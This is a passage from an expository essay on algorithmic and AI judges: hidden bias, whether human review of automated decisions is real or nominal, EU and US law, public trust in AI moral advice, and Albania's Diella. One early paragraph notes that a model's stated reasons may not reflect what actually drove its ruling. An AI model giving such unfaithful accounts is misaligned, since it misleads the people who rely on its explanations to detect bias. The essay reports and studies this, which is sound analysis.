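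Training can also push a model in a direction that nobody chose. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers favoured the government and corporations more than people's answers did, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models had to give a number without any reasoning. There is no evidence that developers intended these leanings. Perhaps governments and large companies produce more of the legal text that models learn from.

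Reading a model's rulings may not reveal such a tendency. Posner warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and that models learn from law's "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions. A model can cite the right precedents when it rules for a company even if it would not have ruled the same way for a consumer. Human judges' stated reasons are unreliable too, but a party who knows that a judge owns shares in the company can ask for another judge.

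A court could adapt Hu and colleagues' test for gender bias to check for this kind of bias, by swapping the roles of the company and the consumer in otherwise identical files and comparing the rulings. But the court would need the supplier's permission to run the program on altered cases, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

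## What a human reviewer adds, in appearance and in fact

Many institutions that use an algorithmic judge leave the final decision to a human. In hiring, 80% of organisations with AI tools say they don't reject anyone without human review, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. A hybrid procedure, in which an algorithm recommends and a human decides, could combine the algorithm's consistency with the human's knowledge of the case. But if the human approves every recommendation, the algorithm is effectively making the decisions.

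### A brief review satisfies most people

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues tested whether a hybrid procedure removes the fairness gap that three of them had earlier measured in court cases. In two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail or arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. According to a University of Hong Kong seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the researchers also varied whether the human reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly.

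People again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. The hybrid procedure, even when the human barely examined the case, closed this gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

Comparisons by race give inconsistent evidence on whether people who distrust the courts are less reassured by the presence of a judge. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) reports that, in the first of its two experiments, the gap between human and algorithmic courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Across both experiments, Black participants rated the hybrid court as less fair than White participants did, whereas Fine, Berthelot and Marsh found that Black participants thought AI-assisted judges were fairer than White participants did.

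Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar overall pattern among 264 people, who rated an AI judge as less fair than a human but saw little difference between a human and a hybrid. This is weak evidence that people consider human and hybrid judges equally fair. If the researchers divided participants evenly, only 88 people saw each kind of judge, and an experiment of that size would often miss a gap as large as the one in the original bail experiment.

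People sometimes care how much work the human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about deciding where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the procedure was and how accurate its predictions were.

| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
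|---|---|---|
| A human who sees the algorithm's assessment and always does their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm's assessment alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Here a diligent reviewer scored higher than either the human or the algorithm alone, partly because people expected more accurate results. But a human who usually just followed the algorithm scored about the same as a human working alone. The difference was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

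The low score for the algorithm deciding alone hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for people's beliefs about accuracy, but in the earlier court experiments such beliefs seemed to explain more than a quarter of the gap. So some people may want a human for reasons other than catching mistakes, as the American job seekers seemed to. Perhaps they want someone who can be held responsible.

### Human-washing

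If a brief review reassures people as much as a thorough one, an institution can improve its image without improving its decisions. Chen and colleagues call this "human-washing", the use of nominal human oversight to make a flawed automated process look legitimate.

In the benefits agency example, the AI gets 600 of 10,000 decisions wrong. An official who spends 30 seconds on each case could approve them all in about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. If the official notices 30 of the mistakes, 570 remain, but the agency can truthfully say that a human has approved every decision. Giving each claimant a 20-minute hearing would take more than 3,300 hours. In the earlier court experiments, an algorithm needed both a hearing and an interpretable decision to match a human who offered neither. An agency that cares mainly about appearances would therefore have good reason to choose the 30-second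 review.

The agency may also sincerely believe that its official protects people, and the public's assumption has some basis, since even a quick look might reveal that a file belongs to somebody else. Whether reviewers also catch less obvious mistakes depends a good deal on who they are and what they know.

### Reviewers who follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it causes. An official may overlook a problem because the system didn't raise an alert, or may follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, a fraud investigator might ignore a suspicious claim because it has a low risk score, or stop someone's payments because of a high risk score that their payslips show is wrong.

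In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with AI recommendations. The applicants were equally qualified men of different races. People chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they chose the candidates it preferred about 90% of the time. Because the applicants were equally qualified, following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and the reviewers might have objected to someone clearly worse. But discrimination often consists of choices that each look defensible, so the bias is visible only across many of them.

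Professionals in a European Commission experiment were less compliant, but they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as one programmed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). About 1,400 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, and they followed the AI's recommendation 55% of the time. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), points out that the professionals also tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

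Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. Researchers in the Netherlands gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. People followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, which counts against automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, conducted soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

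A reviewer who corrects only some of an algorithm's errors can make an even-handed procedure unfair. Suppose an algorithm wrongly gives low ratings to 10 good teachers from a majority group and 10 from a minority group, and teachers with low ratings are dismissed. If the reviewer overturns six of the majority teachers' ratings but only two of the minority teachers', four majority teachers and eight minority teachers still lose their jobs. Each correction is an improvement, but together they create a disparity that the algorithm didn't have.

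### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Judges seem to have the opposite habit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not clearly differ from those of judges without the tool. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time.

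Recommendations can still matter in close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the tool recommended release, so the judge may follow the advice without trusting it any more.

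Frequent overruling shows that judges are exercising their authority, but it doesn't show that they are improving the decisions. For decisions with two options, such as release or jail, the effect is easy to calculate:

mistakes after review = *E* + *O* − 2*C*

If an algorithm makes *E* wrong recommendations and a judge overrules *O* recommendations, *C* of which were wrong, the total number of mistakes is *E* + *O* − 2*C*. Suppose the algorithm makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the judge overrules 300 recommendations at random. About 30 of the 300 will have been wrong. The judge corrects those 30 but reverses about 270 correct ones, so the total rises to about 100 + 300 − 60 = 340 mistakes.

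Overruling reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overruled recommendations were wrong. In this example, even a judge who corrected all 100 mistakes would introduce 200 new ones by overruling 200 correct recommendations. Overruling well also gets harder as algorithms improve. When 40% of recommendations are wrong, a judge needs to be only slightly better than chance at picking which ones to overrule, but when 5% are wrong, the judge needs to be more than ten times better than chance.

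Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well bail judges override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were much less likely than the worse ones to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges picked out what was relevant. The study covered only 62 judges, so the 10% amounts to about six people.

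In Virginia, judges' departures from the tool's advice tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. Departures related to age, marriage and employment were mostly lenient. Some of this leniency may have been deliberate mercy. A sentence has purposes other than preventing reoffending, so a judge who spares a young father from prison may be making a better decision even if the prediction behind it is worse. Accuracy is therefore a better test of overruling in bail cases than in sentencing.

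Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use algorithms better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that people are less prone to automation bias when they have to answer to others. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, apparently because accountability made them more afraid of releasing the wrong person. The judges soon returned to their earlier behavior, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

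### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for instance when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually ask for a human to intervene. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of such a review.

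Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European regulators have said that adding a token human reviewer isn't enough to avoid it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A case can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. It is less clear how strong the score's influence must be, and a judge who follows 70% of an algorithm's recommendations would be a difficult case.

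The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, benefits and courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

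American courts have relied on the judge's discretion instead. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

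The law professor Aziz Huq argued in 2020 against a general right to a human decision. Huq considered whether such a right could rest on accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, or harm to others, and concluded that none of these justifies a general right. Humans can also be inaccurate and give poor reasons. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protections against unfair procedure, invasion of privacy and discrimination.

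Such a right would help a claimant facing a biased program more than a right to see an equally biased official. But a claimant would find it hard to use alone, because showing that a program is badly calibrated requires data on thousands of other people, whereas anyone can explain their own circumstances to a human. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise but thinks human judgment is necessary where a decision depends on ethics or context.

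### The case against relying on oversight

Green mainly disputes the belief that a human reviewer makes a doubtful algorithm safe. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't fill the role these policies give them. Explanations of the algorithm's output can even increase people's trust in wrong advice.

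Part of the difficulty is that a court adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than judges do, then asks judges to spot its bad predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983, writing about factories.

According to Green, oversight rules also let leaders shift blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective hadn't chosen to buy it.

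Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Green thinks an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that is too unreliable to use without a human.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the algorithm to show some wrong risk scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. The résumé screeners had no independent check on the AI, which may be why they did so much worse.

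This result and the success of a few bail judges suggest that reviewers can help when they know something relevant that the algorithm doesn't. A court could record how well each judge overrules the algorithm and give more freedom to those who do it well, but it would need many cases per judge to distinguish skill from luck.

Green's remedy also has a weakness. If people think a brief review is as fair as a thorough one, they may vote for a plan that offers only a brief one. The vote would then protect them less than the requirement to show beforehand that the review works.

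### Telling a real review from a nominal one

An agency can measure whether its reviewers are doing more than signing, but it needs several measures, because each can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Too little time to read the file | A slow reviewer may still defer |
| Access to evidence | The reviewer sees only the score | A reviewer may have the file and never open it |
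| Override rate | Close to zero, or more than twice the algorithm's error rate | The right rate depends on how often the algorithm is wrong |
| Accuracy of overrides | Fewer than half correct a mistake | The truth may be unknown or disputed |

Reviewers who have the power to change an algorithm's result may not be able to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Advisers could change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor describes heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

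An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the algorithm is right. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, the officers may be doing an excellent job, but if it is right only 80% of the time, they are leaving at least 15 of every 20 mistakes uncorrected. Requiring reviewers to disagree with the algorithm a certain number of times would not ensure better review, because they could meet the target by overruling it at random.

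To find out whether overrides are accurate, a benefits agency could have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's recommendation or the first official's decision. The sample would include cases where the first official agreed with the algorithm, because checking only the overrides would miss wrong recommendations that the first official accepted. In bail cases, a court can't observe how defendants it jailed would have behaved if released, so it has to compare judges, as Angelova and colleagues did.

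Another method comes from airport security, where software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and test their performance. An agency could add files with deliberately wrong recommendations to a reviewer's work and withdraw them before they affect anyone. It would also have to include files with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

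Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the algorithm's. Green and the EDPS both mention this as a way to reduce automation bias. Reviewing this way takes about as long as deciding without an algorithm, which removes much of the saving that leads agencies to automate. An agency that can't do this for every case could do it for a random tenth of them and count how often reviewers abandon a correct decision after seeing a wrong recommendation.

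## Trusting AI with moral and political decisions

A benefits program that checks whether a claimant's income is below a limit applies a rule. Somebody still has to set that limit, and the choice depends on values as well as facts. Many people rate AI's moral arguments highly, but far fewer want it to choose the rules.

### Guessing who wrote a moral judgment

In a Turing test, a computer passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) applied this idea to moral judgments. Qian works at Google DeepMind. Thirty people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged whether the acts in 60 scenarios were appropriate and explained why. Some scenarios were everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people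 towards one, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

Another 230 people then read a selection of the answers. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older version and 71% when they came from the newer one, compared with 50% expected by chance. The AI's answers were longer, had fewer typos and used "I" less often. After the older version's answers were shortened and typos were added, accuracy fell below 60%.

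Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed more with humans about everyday choices but more with the AI about personal dilemmas. They suggest that people may value deliberate reasoning when a dilemma stirs strong emotions. But their measure averaged agreement with the verdict and with the reasons, so people may have preferred the AI's verdicts rather than its reasoning.

In all three kinds of scenario, people agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. They could still prefer the AI's answers in personal dilemmas because they often guessed the source wrong. Suppose people read 100 answers from each source and correctly identify the source of 70% of them. The table gives invented numbers for how many answers they might agree with.

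| | Believed to be AI | Believed to be human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 42 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 66 of 100 |
| Written by a human | 12 of 30 | 49 of 70 | 61 of 100 |
| Total | 54 of 100 | 73 of 100 | |

Here people agree with more of the AI's answers than the humans' (66 versus 61), but with fewer of the answers they think came from AI than of those they think came from humans (54 versus 73).

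This pattern doesn't prove that people marked answers down because they thought a machine had written them, because the participants chose the labels themselves. Someone who disliked an answer may have then attributed it to the machine. Garcia and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people who agreed with an answer preferred to credit a human with it. Researchers have to control who sees a label to measure its effect.

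### Comparisons with students and an expert

How good AI's moral reasoning looks also depends on whose reasoning it is compared with. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, one passage was written by GPT-4 and the other by an undergraduate. The researchers picked the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first attempt.

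Participants who didn't know that any of the passages came from a computer thought GPT-4's passages had a more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous author than the students' passages, but saw no clear difference in compassion. GPT-4's advantage was moderate. On a scale from −10 (the student wins every pair) to 10 (GPT-4 wins every pair), the average was 3.0 for intelligence, 2.1 for agreement and 1.2 for virtue. A score of 2 could mean six wins for GPT-4 and four for the students.

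Only seven participants suspected that a machine had written some of the passages. Once the researchers told them, 80% identified the AI's passage in more than half of the pairs. Participants rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.4 out of 5, although most had just preferred the AI's answers.

Undergraduates are a fairly low standard of comparison, and most of the acts were easy to judge. Explaining why it is wrong to rob someone at gunpoint, for example, doesn't require choosing between competing values. Readers send harder dilemmas to The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

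*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's on 20 of these dilemmas. GPT-4 was given one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. The raters were members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy, and none of them knew who had written each piece of advice. They found both sources about equally useful when they judged each piece separately, but when they had to choose between two pieces, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy also chose GPT-4's slightly more often than not, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

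Meincke and colleagues also describe an earlier study, apparently by Dillion and colleagues, of the newer GPT-4o. People rated its ethical advice as more trustworthy and correct than advice from a representative sample of humans, and GPT-4o also had an advantage over Appiah. Language models can therefore write moral advice that readers value as highly as an expert's. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

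### The advice and the adviser

Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 people into three groups to see how much the source matters.

| What people saw | What they chose between | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Receiving advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, labelled | Which advice is more useful | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabelled | Which advice is more useful | 46.3% |

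The researchers conclude that aversion diminishes once people see how good the advice is. This is plausible, but the first group answered a different question from the others. People may want to talk to a human expert for reasons unrelated to which text is more useful, such as the chance to feel understood. The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner because only the labels differed. Naming the sources moved about 7% of choices from the AI to the human.

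Labelled ratings differ from blind ones because they reflect what people think of the author as well as the text. Some of that difference may be prejudice, but it can be reasonable to care who is advising you. If a friend tells you to forgive your brother, you take the advice seriously partly because your friend knows you both. A persuasive argument is also weaker evidence of sincere conviction when it comes from a language model, which can produce an equally fluent argument for the opposite conclusion.

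Beliefs about the author matter even more when a machine makes the decision itself. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies of driving, law, medicine and war. In all four fields, people objected to machines making moral decisions, even when the decisions turned out well, apparently because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. The researchers tried to reduce this aversion in different ways, including limiting the machine to giving advice. Some showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

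These results conflict with the newer ones less than they seem to. Bigman and Gray asked who should decide, while Meincke and colleagues mostly asked which advice was better. A family could think a chatbot gave wise advice about a dying relative's treatment and still insist that only a person should make the decision.

Labels affect people's judgments only if people see them and still care about them. An official could paste an AI's moral reasoning into a letter and sign it, and few readers would suspect that an AI wrote it. Blind ratings better predict how people would respond to that letter. The labelled comparison is more relevant to someone who knowingly consults a chatbot, and in that comparison people already chose the AI nearly half the time. The 72.6% who wanted a human expert had seen no advice, so that figure may become less predictive as more people try chatbots for themselves.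 But labelled ratings remain essential for decisions about authority, because people can't meaningfully consent to an AI judge they don't know about.

High ratings also don't show that the advice is right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on practice cases. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Ethicists often disagree, even about general principles, so whoever chose the ethicist also chose the program's values. Today's language models learn from far more people, but their developers still decide which answers to reward.

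### AI and elected representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, runs international surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 1,103 internet users in 69 countries answered questions about AI and democracy. Of the respondents, 67% were under 35, and the organisation says the survey isn't a representative poll.

| View | Share |
|---|---|
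| AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| Would prefer AI to apply existing rules quickly, over a longer in-person meeting | 33.0% |
| Would most like AI to help them understand community issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Would most like a human to make community decisions for them | 8.4% |
| Would most like AI to make community decisions for them | 3.7% |
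| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans | 65.8% |

About ten times as many people thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives as wanted AI to decide for their community. The first question compared AI with politicians. In the second, people could also choose to decide for themselves, and few wanted another person or a machine to decide instead. Someone can therefore prefer AI to politicians without wanting AI to govern. Frustration may also play a part, since 48.7% said one of the main obstacles to having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything.

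The survey supports a distinction between applying rules and making them. A third of respondents would let AI apply existing rules to get a quick answer, but two thirds would never let it decide what the rules should be. The distinction isn't perfect, because 70.6% also said AI should never set a criminal sentence, which involves both applying the law and judging what someone deserves.

More accurate AI might not change these answers, because people gave them after being told to assume greater accuracy. But it is unclear what would make a law accurate. A program might correctly predict that a higher fuel tax would cut pollution and make rural families poorer, but that prediction doesn't determine whether the cut in pollution justifies the poverty. At least 45% of every demographic group accepted the explanation that humans should decide because they, unlike the AI, have to live with the result.

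Results on politicians also vary widely between surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. The organisation's research director, Zarinah Agnew, gives 37% for a comparison with the government. The samples, and perhaps the wording, were different, so the gap between 58% and the ninth round's 36.6% doesn't show that support fell. People may also think differently about their local council and their national parliament.

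### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to The New Daily's *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025), Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and make them "100 per cent free of corruption". An official can take a bribe, give in to a threat or favour a relative, whereas a program has no family to favour. Alfapress' *New York Times*, a summary of an interview with that newspaper, reports Rama's argument that fair dealing is difficult in a country where everyone is related.

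Legally, Diella has never been a minister. The decree that approved the cabinet left it out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. This arrangement is probably safer than the one Rama announced, because voters can remove a prime minister but can't punish a program. But it may not be enough. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albanian law doesn't define who is accountable for what an AI does.

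Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still a chatbot a year later, and that there was no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. The court case concerns the actor Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to lend the online assistant her face and voice, but not to become a minister. The government rejects her claim.

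By late 2026, the plan had become more modest. The government Media and Information Agency's page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* describes a new purchasing system in which AI would help analyse risks and prepare documents, while humans would make the decisions. Diella would also collect each company's details from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to gather the paperwork. Rama said Diella was still being prepared for its wider role in checking specifications and bids.

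In the same speech, Rama said that the share of purchases made without competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the year before the speech. If these figures are right, Albania made most of that improvement through ordinary reforms, before an AI had any known role in awarding contracts.

Prosecutors have accused leaders of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. A court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials in December 2025. By August 2026 the agency's director and deputy director faced charges, but prosecutors hadn't indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The tenders under suspicion didn't include Diella's development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported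 that the agency was still under investigation on Diella's first anniversary as "minister".

The charges may prove unfounded, and they don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But they do reveal a weakness in Rama's argument. A program that nobody can bribe still depends on people who might take bribes. Suppose it scores two bids for a road. Company A gets 90 points for price and 60 for experience, and company B gets 60 for price and 90 for experience. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins:

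company A: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78

company B: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72

If price counts for only 40%, the totals are reversed and B wins. An official who knows roughly what each company will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weights, and the program will apply them consistently. The official may have honest reasons for either weighting, since a government has to decide how much extra to pay for an experienced builder.

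An AI could still make some kinds of corruption harder. If officials had to publish the scoring weights before any bids arrived, and outsiders could rerun the calculation, nobody could quietly change a score afterwards. A spreadsheet would offer the same protection. A language model might also flag problems such as a specification that fits only one supplier, but someone outside the agency would have to see the warning and be able to act on it.

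### Distrusting the companies and preferring the machine

People who are open to AI in government don't necessarily trust the companies that make it. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons don't like the big AI companies. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Euronews, 2026) reports that surveys in Europe and the United States found the public more wary of AI than impressed by it, and that people also distrust the executives promoting it.

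The people who distrust AI companies may not be the same people who think AI would decide better than politicians. If 60% of a population held the first view and 37% the second, nobody would have to hold both, since the two add up to only 97%. If the second figure were 58%, as in 2025, at least 18% would have to hold both. The surveys covered different populations, so we can't work out the real overlap from them.

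A person can hold both views consistently. A voter can distrust both AI and politicians but distrust politicians more. She may also judge the product separately from its maker. Agnew reports that people trust AI chatbots more than they trust companies or community leaders. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rent increase and gets a patient, useful answer has used the chatbot firsthand, but probably knows the company behind it mainly from the news.

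This separation is reasonable when the chatbot gives advice that she can compare with other sources. It is much harder to defend if the chatbot holds political authority, because whoever controls the model can change how it decides. A parliament usually has to debate and vote on a change to the law in public, but a company can update a model overnight without telling voters which of their interests now count for less.

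## How these preferences can lead to premature or excessive delegation

Delegation is premature if an institution lets a system decide cases before anyone has shown that it handles that kind of case reliably. It is excessive if the system decides kinds of cases the evidence doesn't cover, or if the authority is harder to take back than the evidence justifies. A city that lets a program decide parking appeals after a week of tests is delegating prematurely. If the program proves reliable, the city delegates excessively if it then uses the program for evictions without new tests, or dismisses all the people who could decide appeals.

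Public preference for algorithmic judges can contribute to premature or excessive delegation, because people's reasons for wanting one often have little to do with how well a particular one works. Researchers have tested some of the steps by which this could happen, but the final step, in which an institution gives up authority it should have kept, is mostly conjecture.

### Demand from people who distrust human judges

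Several experiments found that people who expect prejudice from humans are more interested in algorithms. The legal journalist Elie Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, understands why some Black Americans expect AI to be fairer, but thinks it won't be. Private companies design the systems, keep secret how they work, and can change them without telling anyone. Mystal knew of no official study of the accuracy or bias of COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, and relied on a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. A defendant who distrusts her judge may be right to prefer COMPAS, but she has no good way to check whether it would treat her more fairly.

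This demand may be smaller than it seems. Mystal points out that all racial groups in Fine, Berthelot and Marsh's experiment preferred judges who relied on human expertise alone, so Black participants were only less opposed to AI than the others. People who distrust the courts often have little influence over how courts are run, so it is unclear how their preference would become policy.

Companies can still sell AI judgment to people who distrust an institution. In spring 2026 the businessman Aron D'Souza launched Objection AI, a "private AI tribunal" that judged whether claims in the media were true. Parmar (2026), in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, notes that just 28% of Americans trust the media, and D'Souza offered the tribunal as a cheap way to challenge a story. One case was whether the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted a "horse dewormer" as a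 Covid cure, which recordings could largely settle. Another was Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal. It is hard to see how anyone could have tested an AI on such a question beforehand.

The site went offline in late May. D'Souza said the team was rebuilding it because customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. If so, customers were pushing the tribunal towards harder cases within weeks of its launch. The tribunal was easy to close because it had replaced nobody, and courts could still hear defamation claims.

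An institution that wants to win over people who distrust its judges could publish how often the judges and the proposed system each make mistakes about those people, who could then compare the error rates instead of guessing.

### A machine to take the blame

Officials may also want an algorithm because it seems neutral. People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and Albright suggests that bail judges follow lenient recommendations partly because doing so protects them from criticism. This is some evidence that officials can shift blame to an algorithm, but it is conjecture that they adopt one for that reason. When Albania's prime minister advertised Diella as incorruptible, for example, he may have believed it rather than been trying to avoid blame.

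Blaming an algorithm may not protect officials for long. Dutch respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. In Australia, the inquiry into Robodebt referred six people to an anti-corruption commission. But the resignation and referrals came years after the harmful decisions, and such delayed consequences are less of a deterrent to officials who expect to have left their posts by then.

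In AI arbitration, blame can fall on the human who reviews the machine's work. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let somebody else settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), a human arbitrator is ultimately responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. The parties at least know whom to hold responsible, but the association, not the arbitrator, chose and trained the system.

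It would be fairer to hold the reviewer responsible for the quality of the review and a named senior official responsible for the decision to use the system. Clear rules on compensation would also help. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, chairs a taskforce that published a statement on AI liability in July 2026. Vos (2026) says in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that the taskforce thinks English law is likely to make a business liable if its chatbot harms consumers by giving them false information.

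### From small construction disputes to harder cases

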